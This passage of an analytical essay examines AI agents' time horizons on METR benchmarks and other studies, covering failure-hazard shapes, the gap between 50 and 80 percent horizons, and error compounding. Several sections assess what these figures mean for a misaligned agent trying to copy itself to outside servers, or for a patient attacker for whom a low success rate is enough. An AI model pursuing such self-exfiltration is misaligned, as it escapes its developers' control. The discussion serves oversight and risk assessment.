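Repeated runs of the same task contain the missing information. The chance that two runs both succeed is p², which doubles the exponent to 2Zt^c. Making the task longer by a factor of 2^(1/c) would double the exponent too. Two successes are therefore as likely as one success on a task of the same difficulty Z that is 2^(1/c) times as long. As this is true for every value of Z, it is also true of the average:

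$$\text{pass}^2(t) = S\left(2^{1/c}\,t\right)$$

The factor 2^(1/c), called the stretch here, is 2 when the hazard is constant, above 2 when the hazard falls during a task, and below 2 when the hazard rises. If an agent always solves some tasks and never solves others, the stretch is 1, because requiring a second success on the same task doesn't change the success rate.

The differences that Zhao needs to detect are small. For tasks at the 50 percent horizon of a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8, two runs of the same task both succeed 33 percent of the time if the hazard falls as fast as the curve permits (c = 0.8), 36 percent if it is constant, and 43 percent if it rises with c = 2. These figures depend on having many tasks and independent runs.

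Zhao's result about the direction of the hazard does not depend on the exact formula for p. If the average hazard up to each point in a task never increases as the task goes on, the stretch must be at least 2 at every length. So if the other assumptions hold, a stretch clearly below 2 is evidence that the average hazard increases at some point in the task.

Across hundreds of combinations of models and ways of selecting tasks in METR's data, Zhao found no 95 percent interval for the stretch that lay entirely above 2. As Zhao points out, failing to detect a falling hazard is weaker than showing that the hazard does not fall.

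For the five strongest models in the first suite, TH1.0, the intervals lay entirely below 2. These are the results when Zhao compared only runs that METR had started in different batches, converted from Zhao's estimates of 1/c:

| Model in TH1.0 | Estimated stretch | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.30 | 1.15 to 1.70 |
| o3 | 1.31 | 1.13 to 1.70 |
| GPT-5 | 1.23 | 1.09 to 1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.35 | 1.12 to 1.73 |
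| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.18 | 1.02 to 1.52 |

TH1.1 gives a weaker result. Only five of the strongest models had enough runs in different batches, and the intervals for two of them, Claude 4 Opus and Claude Opus 4.6, include 2. With all runs included, nine of ten strong models have intervals below 2.

In *The reliability gap*, Merlet Echavarría (2026) analysed the same METR runs and reached similar numbers. Merlet Echavarría asked how much shorter a task must be for four runs to all succeed half the time, compared with one run. Zhao reports averages across models of 2.33 times shorter in TH1.0 and 2.39 times in TH1.1, whereas a constant hazard would give four times. Merlet Echavarría treats the result as a gap in reliability and does not discuss how the hazard changes. Because the data are the same, the agreement is not independent confirmation.

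### Doubts about the rising hazard

Zhao's method requires repeated runs of the same task to be independent. If METR launches several runs together, a shared technical fault could make them all fail, and the extra agreement would look like a rising hazard. Comparing runs from different batches avoids this problem unless the same cause affects every batch. Zhao also tests for extra agreement within batches, but in simulations with a correlation of 0.1, the test detected it at most 13 percent of the time. However, for such correlation alone to explain the TH1.0 results for the strongest models, it would have to be at least 0.57.

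The choice of tasks could also distort the estimate, because the method assumes the same mix of easy and hard tasks at every length, and METR built its short and long tasks separately. The estimate could also be distorted if METR reran some tasks more often because they were hard, and nobody can tell from the success and failure records alone whether it did.

Human times are a particular concern in TH1.1. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with people, none of the ten strong models had an interval below 2. The same was true of the six models with enough data when Zhao kept only the tasks with estimated times. Across all eligible models, the median stretch was 1.6 with both kinds of task, 1.7 with only timed tasks and almost exactly 2 with only estimated ones. Random error in human times can't easily explain why the combined data show a rising hazard, because it would normally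 push the stretch up and hide one. A difference between the kinds of task in each group might explain it, but Zhao did not identify the cause.

Zhao also assumes that the average success curve is log-logistic. A more flexible curve gave intervals too wide to be informative. Zhao does not correct the many intervals for multiple comparisons, so a few could fall below 2 by chance. Four strong models appear in both suites, so they do not provide fresh evidence. The paper is a preprint. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote and checked the code, and drafted the text. Zhao takes responsibility for having personally checked the proofs and results.

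Even if the estimates are right, a stretch below 2 could arise because difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a task takes a human, rather than because errors compound during a run. Longer projects may, for example, require kinds of planning that short ones don't.

The evidence is much stronger for large differences between tasks than for whether the hazard rises or falls within a task. The differences between tasks are supported by a simple count, in which 83 percent of run sets were unanimous. The estimate of a rising hazard depends on many assumptions and on small differences in how often two runs agree.

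Mahendrakar (2026), in *Three hazards under one horizon*, offers a way to reconcile the competing models. In Zhao's summary, a constant hazard, errors that accumulate step by step, and a log-logistic curve describe different levels of the same data. An agent could make more mistakes later in a run while the average curve for a whole suite of tasks flattened out, because the very long tasks it completes are the easy ones. Mahendrakar writes in the subtitle that the trend in 50 percent horizons "barely depends on which is right", whereas every forecast of high reliability does depend on it. Forecasts of rare success on very long tasks depend just as heavily on which model is right.

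Mahendrakar recommends that evaluators run each task repeatedly and publish the spread of success rates across tasks, not just the average. Readers could then tell whether a 5 percent success rate means a small chance of success on every task or near-certain success on a few. Zhao proposes testing agents on the same task at several lengths to learn how the hazard changes. For instance, agents could be asked to complete the first quarter of a task, the first half and then the whole, with repeated runs of each. Researchers could also insert errors and see whether the agent recovers.

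Some experiments already score agents at each step. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested mostly small or older models on synthetic tasks and found that accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last third.

### Average success and one particular aim

A success rate on METR's suite is an average over many different tasks, but an agent with a misaligned aim is interested in one. The log-logistic curve gives an agent a 2.5 percent chance of completing a project 100 times as long as its horizon. The agent might have that chance at every project of that length, or it might reliably complete one in 40 and never complete the others. If its aim is to copy itself to outside servers and keep running there for months, the developer needs to know whether it can complete that particular project, which the average doesn't show.

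An AI can be unusually good at a particular problem, so a developer also can't assume that a new agent will fail at a dangerous project just because earlier agents with similar horizons did. Testing the new agent several times on a task that closely resembles the project would give better evidence than a longer general suite.

The cause of the slow decline matters less to someone who is watching a single run and doesn't know how hard the task is. Suppose the run is still on track after ten times as much work as the agent's horizon. Under a constant hazard, its chance of staying on track for as much work again is 0.1 percent. On the Weibull curve it is 24 percent, and on the log-logistic curve 61 percent. These chances are the same whether the agent has become less error-prone or merely has an easy task. Either way, a run that has gone well for a long time is more concerning than one that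 has just begun, provided that a long task behaves like a shorter one that continues.

The cause does matter if the developer stops the run. An agent that had become less likely to fail by learning about the project would lose that advantage if it had to start again without its notes or memory. If the project was easy for that agent, a new run would be as likely to succeed as the first. Stopping the run would gain time, but the developer would still have to make the project harder or prevent the agent from trying again.

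## The gap between the 50 percent and 80 percent time horizons

An agent that only needs to succeed half the time can take on much longer tasks than one that has to succeed nearly every time. METR's 80 percent horizons are the main published evidence of how much longer. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If a misaligned agent had to succeed four times out of five to be dangerous, the 27-minute horizon would be the relevant one, and it was about the same as for older models. But the 80 percent horizon is harder to measure than the 50 percent horizon and depends more on how METR fits its curve.

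### What each curve predicts

On METR's log-logistic curve, an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time when (t/h)^β equals 1/4. On a Weibull curve, it does so when (t/h)^κ equals log₂(1/0.8), which is 0.32. Solving for t gives the 80 percent horizon as a share of the 50 percent horizon:

$$\frac{t_{80}}{h} = 4^{-1/\beta} \ \text{(log-logistic)}, \qquad \frac{t_{80}}{h} = 0.32^{1/\kappa} \ \text{(Weibull)}$$

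With a κ of 1, the Weibull formula gives the 0.32 of the half-life model.

| Curve | 80 percent horizon as a share of the 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon if the 50 percent horizon is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.32 | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 0.28 | 3 hours 24 minutes |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 0.25 | 3 hours |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 0.18 | 2 hours 7 minutes |
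| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 0.15 | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.61 | 0.10 | 1 hour 14 minutes |

The gap between the two time horizons is wider when the curve of success rate against task length is flatter. An agent with a flat curve still completes some very long tasks, but it also fails fairly often on short ones.

METR fits a log-logistic curve to each agent's results and calculates both horizons from it. The ratio of the 80 percent horizon to the 50 percent horizon therefore depends only on the fitted β, so we can't use it to judge whether a log-logistic curve was the right choice. A ratio of 0.25 means that METR's fitted β was 1, but a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.82 would have the same ratio.

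### What METR has measured

These are METR's estimates for four Anthropic models. The figure of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*.

| Model | Task suite | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1.0 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.0 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
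| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1, before the March 2026 correction | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 0.07 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | TH1.1 | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | at most 0.25 |

Time horizons from TH1.1 aren't directly comparable with those from the earlier suite. When METR moved to the new suite, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Each estimate changed somewhat, but the new ones generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

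These figures don't show the gap steadily closing. It widened sharply between the first two models, and for Claude Mythos Preview the ratio could be anything up to 0.25, because METR's suite can't reliably measure a 50 percent horizon above 16 hours. OpenAI's models show no clear trend either. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, their 80 percent horizons in TH1.0 were between about a seventh and a quarter of their 50 percent horizons.

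The ratio is also noisy. METR gives Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Even if the 80 percent horizon were exactly 27 minutes, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.25. A main author of METR's 2025 paper wrote that they had no idea whether the true 50 percent horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half. Lee quotes METR's David Rein making the same point about Claude Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

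Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope for all AIs usually predicts unseen results better than separate slopes, which also suggests that the agents may have similar slopes. If all agents had a slope (β) of about 0.8, the true ratio would be 0.18 for each of them, and the differences in the table would be mostly chance.

### How success on long tasks can lower the 80 percent horizon

METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. If a new model solves more of the long tasks than its predecessor and just as many of the short ones, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which lowers the success rate it predicts for short tasks. METR warns that doing better on tasks near the 20 percent horizon can therefore reduce the 80 percent horizon.

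Suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon of two hours and a β of 1, which puts its 80 percent horizon at 30 minutes. Its successor solves many more long tasks, and the new fit has a 50 percent horizon of five hours and a β of 0.55, which lowers the 80 percent horizon to 24 minutes. Someone who saw only the 80 percent horizons would conclude that the successor was less dependable, even though the only change was that it did better on long tasks.

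This may be part of what happened with Claude Opus 4.5, whose two horizons imply a β of just under 0.6, compared with about 1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its low 80 percent horizon could also reflect real failures on short tasks. Telling these explanations apart would require its success rates on short tasks, which can't be recovered from the two published horizons.

A more flexible curve would avoid the problem. In its list of limits, METR recommends one that can bend differently at the top and bottom, provided that success never rises with task length. METR had not used such a curve because it had too few tasks to fit more parameters and wanted a method that was easy to understand. It also refits its curves about 300,000 times to produce its confidence intervals, and a more complicated curve would slow that down. In the same list, METR says the 80 percent horizon was "kind of an afterthought/robustness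 check".

### Whether the two horizons grow at the same speed

In METR's 2025 paper, the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons both doubled about every seven months. METR still describes the two trends as very similar and expects the true horizon at higher success rates to follow them. Witkin, a critic of the benchmark, agrees that the 80 percent horizon improves at a similar rate, but from a much lower level.

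Individual models have followed the trend less closely. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50 percent horizon grew almost fivefold, but the 80 percent horizon grew by a factor of only 1.8. Then, on TH1.1, the 80 percent horizon rose from about one hour for Claude Opus 4.6 to about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Agents may have first learned to complete some long tasks and only later become dependable on shorter ones, but random error around a shared trend would produce much the same pattern.

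A rough calculation suggests that the 80 percent horizon has kept pace with the 50 percent horizon over a longer period. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80 percent horizon doubles for every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, estimates that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. These figures imply a doubling about every four months, which matches the recent pace of the 50 percent horizon. However, the rule comes from METR's own models, so it isn't a separate measurement.

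### An ordinary task and an average over tasks

"An 80 percent chance on a 30-minute task" can mean that the agent has an 80 percent chance of success on a task of ordinary difficulty for its length, or that its success rate averaged over easy and hard 30-minute tasks is 80 percent. In a reanalysis of METR's data published in February 2026, Moss separated the two meanings and found that the choice between them changes the 80 percent horizon by about an order of magnitude.

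An invented example shows how the difference can be so large. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon of 60 minutes on ordinary tasks, with a steep β of 2. A third of tasks are ordinary. Another third are as hard for the agent as ordinary tasks 22 times as long, the factor that Moss reports for a sizeable share of METR's tasks. The last third are as easy as ordinary tasks one twenty-second as long. The agent has an 80 percent chance of success on an ordinary task of 30 minutes. But to average 80 percent across all three kinds, the tasks can be only a little over three minutes long, because the agent has to succeed on some of the hard ones too. The 50 percent horizon is 60 minutes whether it is measured on ordinary tasks or on all three kinds, since the easy and hard tasks cancel out.

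METR's published figure is the second kind. Moss's factor of ten is probably too high, because it depends on the recorded human times being exact.

Merlet Echavarría's October 2026 result on repeated runs helps separate differences between tasks from luck within a run. It found that four runs out of four succeed half the time on tasks roughly 2.4 times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. If the runs were independent and all tasks of the same length were equally hard, each run would need an 84 percent chance of success. On a log-logistic curve with a β of 0.8, the tasks would then have to be eight times shorter than the 50 percent horizon.

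Much of the large gap between METR's two horizons comes from tasks that an agent fails repeatedly, so the gap does not mean that agents are equally erratic when they repeat a task. If an agent has succeeded at a project once, that is a reason to expect it to succeed again, even if the project is harmful and much longer than the agent's 80 percent horizon.

Statistical choices also affect the estimates, as METR's Alexander Barry examined in a March 2026 note, *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*. For example, METR made a correction that month involving regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. Penalizing steep slopes makes the curve flatter and the gap wider. The correction reduced Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon from 14 and a half hours to about 12. With Zhao's estimate of 0.61 for the model's β, the 80 percent horizon would be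 about 1 hour 14 minutes, slightly longer than before, so the gap would have narrowed without any change in the model.

### Why nobody knows the 99 percent horizon

Epoch AI made a rough estimate of the 99 percent horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent multiplies the odds of success by four, and it made the model's horizon four times shorter. A 99 percent success rate means odds of 99 to 1, so by the same pattern the 99 percent horizon should be about 99 times shorter than the 50 percent horizon of an hour, or less than a minute. Epoch AI notes that this extrapolation is naive and that METR's data are unreliable at such high success rates.

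For stronger agents, the 99 percent horizon depends mostly on the assumed curve. If the 50 percent horizon is 12 hours, the 99 percent horizon is 10 minutes under a constant hazard, 2 minutes 18 seconds on the log-logistic curve with β = 0.8, and 37 seconds on the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6. The fitted curves Ord compared differ even more, by a factor of 20.

Measuring a 99 percent horizon directly would require a large set of very short tasks, which METR says are hard to design and hard to time people on. Even a few broken tasks would also distort the result. An agent with a 99 percent success rate should fail about three of 300 tasks of similar length. Three broken tasks would double its failures and make its success rate look like 98 percent. If more than 1 percent of tasks at every length were broken, no agent could reach 99 percent, and every agent's measured 99 percent horizon would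 be zero.

The same thing happens in a milder form at 80 percent. Suppose that one run in ten fails for a reason unrelated to length, such as a misunderstood instruction. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.8, this would cut that horizon by about a quarter, to nine hours, and the 80 percent horizon by more than half, from 2 hours 7 minutes to 54 minutes. Small, constant sources of failure matter far more in ordinary work than in a carefully checked benchmark, so 80 percent horizons should shrink proportionally more than 50 percent horizons when agents move from the benchmark to ordinary work.

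### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published success rates for research tasks that its staff gave to coding agents. The first two rows below are its figures, and the rest are calculated from them. The calculations assume that tasks in the two bands take about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
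| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |
| Success on 4 to 8 hours predicted by a constant hazard | 5 percent | 21 percent |
| 50 percent horizon, log-logistic curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80 percent horizon, log-logistic curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 50 percent horizon, Weibull curve | 35 minutes | 2 hours 11 minutes |
| 80 percent horizon, Weibull curve | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |

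If the hazard were constant, October's success rate would have fallen from 46 percent on the shorter tasks to 21 percent on the longer ones, but it fell only to 35 percent. So the slow decline that METR found on its benchmark also appears in real work. A log-logistic curve through the two October figures has a β of 0.66, and a Weibull curve has a κ of 0.44. Both curves are flatter than is typical of METR's data.

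This is weaker evidence about the agents than it seems, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. If they delegate a long task only when they expect the agent to manage it, the success rate will fall slowly with task length whatever the agent's underlying hazard rate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may also come from changes in what staff delegate. The bias could also go the other way, because researchers who come to trust the agents may give them harder problems, which would hide some of the progress.

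Success also varies with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 72 percent of technical questions but only 29 percent of tasks that involved building environments for training and evaluating models, according to iXBT. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. If the longer tasks include more of the kinds of work that agents find easier, the curve of success against task length will look flatter for that reason alone.

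OpenAI's scoring is also uncertain. In September, OpenAI said that it used an AI classifier to judge whether each session succeeded and excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome. It also reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. According to TechRadar, the November figures count only tasks that agents completed without intervention. That is a better measure for misaligned pursuit, because an agent working against its users could not rely on their help when it got stuck.

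### Naam's case against the benchmark horizons

Naam estimates an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's internal results, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. Naam gets about nine minutes from a similar chart that Google published when it released its Gemini Argon model. The 80 percent horizons expected for such models on METR's benchmark are, by Naam's calculation, 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure, which implies benchmark horizons of roughly six to nine hours.

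An 80 percent horizon of minutes is plausible. The table above lists 80 percent horizons of 10 and 16 minutes for October, calculated only from OpenAI's success rates on much longer tasks. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors. On the log-logistic curve through the October figures, the agent has a 75 percent chance of completing a 25-minute task. If the scoring had wrongly counted one session in 20 as a failure, the true success rate at that length would be about 80 percent, and the 80 percent horizon would be about 25 minutes instead of 16.

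Much of the gap could come from how each organisation measures human time. METR times newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers in its own comparison. A researcher estimating the length of an internal task is more likely to have an experienced colleague in mind. Dividing Naam's gaps by 5 to 18 would leave the benchmark horizons about two to eight times too long. Naam acknowledges a possible tenfold difference in human time but argues that the gaps are too large for this to explain. That argument is fair, but "wrong" is a harsh word for charts that may be off by a factor of three or four after adjusting for whose time is measured.

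There is separate evidence that benchmarks overstate agents' success. In a study of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that had passed the automatic tests. If maintainers rejected that share at every task length, an agent's success rate by their standard could never exceed about 50 percent, so it would have no 80 percent time horizon.

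Naam also argues that the real-world 80 percent horizon is growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend, having found that it lagged far behind an extrapolation of METR's chart from June to October. The two success rates in the table aren't enough to confirm or refute this, because the result depends on which curve is right. From March to October, the 80 percent horizon grew by only 30 percent under the log-logistic curve but tripled under the Weibull curve. The 50 percent horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 or 3.8, depending on the curve. A developer watching only for dependable agents could therefore miss rapid progress by agents that succeed about half the time.

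### Whether 50 percent is too low a bar

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, some commentators worried that the model had outgrown the benchmark. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that this was true only at an arbitrary 50 percent success rate, and that the same tasks left plenty of room for improvement at 80 percent and even more at 95 percent. He argues that unreliability is the central problem with generative AI, and that a chart of 50 percent success does not address it. He also points out that there are no data at 95 or 99 percent, so nobody knows whether time horizons at those rates will keep growing.

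METR largely agrees about the number's limits. It says a 50 percent horizon of some length doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks, since some tasks need a success rate of 98 percent or more to be worth automating. METR prefers 50 percent because estimating the middle of the curve takes fewer tasks, and a few faulty tasks distort the estimate less there.

A reader replying to Marcus argued that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on who checks its work. An agent that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks is a disaster if its output goes directly to customers, but it is extremely useful if a person reviews the results and discards the failures, because each failure then wastes only a little time.

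For some achievements, even a 50 percent success rate is a stricter standard than necessary. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) gives the example of scientific breakthroughs, where any nonzero success rate would be transformative and a higher one would be a bonus. Some misaligned aims may be similar. An AI that needs to copy itself to an outside server only once does not need an 80 percent success rate if failed attempts have no consequences for it.

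For a patient attacker, a 20 percent time horizon would be more informative than the higher bar Marcus demands. If an agent's 50 percent horizon is 12 hours, its 20 percent horizon is 28 hours under a constant hazard, 49 hours on the Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6, and 68 hours on the log-logistic curve with a β of 0.8. The last two are well beyond the 30-hour limit of METR's tasks, so for the strongest agents, the low success rates that matter most to a patient attacker are even less well measured than the high ones.

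## How errors build up or get corrected within a run

A success curve shows how often runs fail at each task length, but not why. An agent might make mistakes at a steady rate, become less accurate after its first mistake, or reach a step it can't do. METR's results can't separate these causes, because METR never gives an agent the same task at two lengths. Other researchers have built artificial tasks that they can lengthen one step at a time, and some of these researchers score every step. The cause affects how worrying a low success rate is, because trying again helps an agent that makes random mistakes but not one that can't do a step.

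### Slips and repairs

Suppose an agent makes a mistake on each step with probability e, and notices and repairs each mistake with probability r before going on. One unrepaired mistake ruins the run. The chance of failing at any given step is then e(1 − r), and the chance of completing n steps is

$$S(n) = \left[1 - e(1-r)\right]^n$$

If an agent has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake at each step and repairs none, it completes 37 percent of 100-step tasks. If it repairs nine mistakes in ten, the failure rate per step drops to 0.1 percent and it completes 90 percent of them. At that repair rate, it would complete 37 percent of 1,000-step tasks, and it would have to repair 99 mistakes in 100 to complete 90 percent.

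This is the half-life model with steps in place of minutes. Halving the number of mistakes doubles the half-life, and so does halving the share that the agent fails to repair, for instance by repairing 95 percent instead of 90. Better tests of its own work could therefore give an agent a much longer horizon, with no change in the underlying AI model. Success rates alone can't show how much an agent relies on repair. An agent that makes one mistake in 1,000 steps and repairs none has the same failure rate, 0.1 percent per step, as an agent that makes a mistake every ten steps and repairs 99 percent of them.

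The formula assumes that a repaired mistake has no further effect. Suppose instead that every mistake, repaired or not, adds one percentage point to the agent's error rate for the rest of the run. If the agent repairs nine mistakes in ten, its success rate on 100 steps falls only from 90 to about 85 percent, but on 300 steps it falls from 74 percent to about a third. The added errors mainly hurt agents that usually recover. They make no difference to an agent that repairs nothing, because its first mistake has already ruined the run.

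### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a long task made up of easy steps. The researchers give the model a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Because the researchers supply both the plan and the knowledge, failures are mostly mistakes in carrying out the plan.

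They tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and did not let them reason in writing before answering. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 percent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of its runs to contain a mistake.

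The "illusion" in the title is that progress looks slow on short tests. If the error rate is constant, raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.5 percent doubles the length of task that a model completes half the time. Sinha and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, because the models they tested became less accurate on later turns. Accuracy fell even though the researchers scored each addition separately from whether the previous total was right.

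To find out why, they rewrote the record of the earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. With a fully correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the text caused part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as they put in more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. Larger models made fewer mistakes but were no less prone to the effect.

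Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, were not affected by earlier mistakes and could do many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100. Sinha and colleagues found that Claude 4 Sonnet could do 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Leading agents now generally reason this way, so the simplest form of self-conditioning may be a problem of older systems. A reasoning model can ignore a wrong sum in its transcript by working it out again, but in a long project, earlier mistakes may be in files that the agent has to build on.

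Serval (2026) shows in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* that a mistake can persist without causing new ones. Serval had the small model Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records without written reasoning, 20 times on each of two machines. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had seen, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers, or report a duplicate if the code had appeared before.

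Without interference, the model never lost count in 8,000 steps on either machine. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, adding 1 correctly each time, and never returned to the correct count. When a message before each record gave the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

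Extra text could also cause mistakes. When irrelevant text preceded every record, the model lost count in all 20 runs on each machine. Giving the model a list of the codes it had already seen reduced its errors in spotting duplicates, but also made it lose count in every run. In a follow-up with irrelevant text, the model made counting errors in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder of the exact count, and in none of 20 with one. The reminder came from a program that already knew the answer, so the experiment shows what perfect checking could do, not what an agent could do alone.

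After step 200, the model made errors in spotting duplicate codes about six times as often as before, because the task became harder as there was more to remember. When the earlier copy of a code was only five or 40 steps back, the model missed no more duplicates late in the run than early on. The additional errors came from duplicates 150 or 300 steps apart, which can only occur late, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as duplicates. Zhao's finding that the hazard may rise within METR's tasks could have a similar explanation, without earlier errors causing later ones.

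### How success falls as a task gets longer

Mittal tested nine models, with up to 671 billion parameters, in 10,664 runs on four kinds of task with two to 32 steps. For each of the 36 combinations of model and task, Mittal compared three ways success could fall as the number of steps grew: a geometric curve (a constant chance of failure per step), a straight line, and a sudden cliff. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 cases and the cliff in the other eight.

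This supports a constant failure rate less strongly than it seems to, because the best-fitting of three shapes can still fit badly. Accuracy also fell from the first to the last third of Mittal's long runs, which conflicts with a constant rate. However, some of that fall may come from earlier mistakes, since later answers in these tasks depend on earlier ones and the agents rarely recovered from an error.

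One of the four tasks required agents to use tools. They had to follow a hidden chain, inspecting each point on it to learn where to go next. These are the success rates of four of the models:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 percent | 100 percent | 87 percent | 13 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 percent | 100 percent | 67 percent | 27 percent |
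| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 percent | 93 percent | 67 percent | 0 percent |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 percent | 100 percent | 20 percent | 7 percent |

Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 13 percent of the time at 16 steps. If its failures at eight steps had been independent slips, it would have succeeded about 76 percent of the time. Each rate appears to rest on only about 15 runs, but the gap is too large to be chance. Tests of up to four steps would have made the model look perfectly reliable.

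METR's curves fall more slowly than Mittal's. Mittal's chains of a given length are all about equally hard, so no unusually easy ones keep the success rate up at long lengths. This fits the view that METR's slow decline comes largely from differences between tasks.

Mittal concludes that failure on long enough tasks is a mathematical certainty. This is true for any constant failure rate above zero, but it doesn't show how long the tasks have to be. Mittal's forecasts for well-known benchmarks don't help, because they contain an error. Mittal gives a 42 percent chance of completing eight steps at 61 percent reliability per step, but the correct figure is 2 percent.

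Mittal also tried to separate the effect of more steps from the effect of longer text. When the agents were given a shortened record of earlier turns, their success fell faster as steps increased, so Mittal attributes the decline to the number of steps. But the shortened record also left out some of the agents' own earlier work, which they may have needed. Other evidence suggests that long texts do cause failures. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents' failures, describes web agents that completed 40 to 50 percent of short tasks but fewer than 10 percent when the same tasks were part of a longer history of interaction. The agents lost track of the objective or got stuck in loops, even though the information they needed was still available.

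Success rates can fall steeply after only a few additions to a task. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet in more than 3,100 runs on progressively longer tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. On the robot tasks, which involved handling coloured cubes, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93 percent on the shortest tasks to 41, 26 and then 7 percent as the tasks got longer. Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 96 to 4 percent. If subtasks had failed independently and at a constant rate, GPT-5-mini would have succeeded on a little over half of the longest robot tasks, even if the number of subtasks had doubled at each stage.

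In the robot tasks, the models couldn't correct mistakes during a run. Each model wrote its whole plan before the simulator carried it out, so it couldn't react if an arm dropped a cube. The sample was also small. The published rates match nine tasks attempted three times each, and results varied widely between repeats.

In the other settings, agents could react to problems, but they often did so badly. To correct a mistake, an agent must notice it and then follow through, and it can fail at either step. One agent was counting errors in log files and noticed that its output had eight lines instead of seven. It opened the file to find out why, then ran an unrelated command and abandoned the problem. Another agent found the order total it was looking for but repeatedly left the page without reporting it, until it ran out of steps.

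Wang and colleagues attribute a large share of the failures to poor planning, forgotten instructions and limited memory, and conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Two models from 2025 are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the time horizons METR measures have grown several-fold since then.

### A recovery on the longest tasks

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), a larger study with more natural tasks, found less decline. It tested ten openly available models in 23,392 runs on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. On average, the models completed 76 percent of tasks that take a person up to five minutes, 60 percent of those that take five to 30 minutes, 51 percent of those that take 30 minutes to two hours, and 52 percent of longer tasks.

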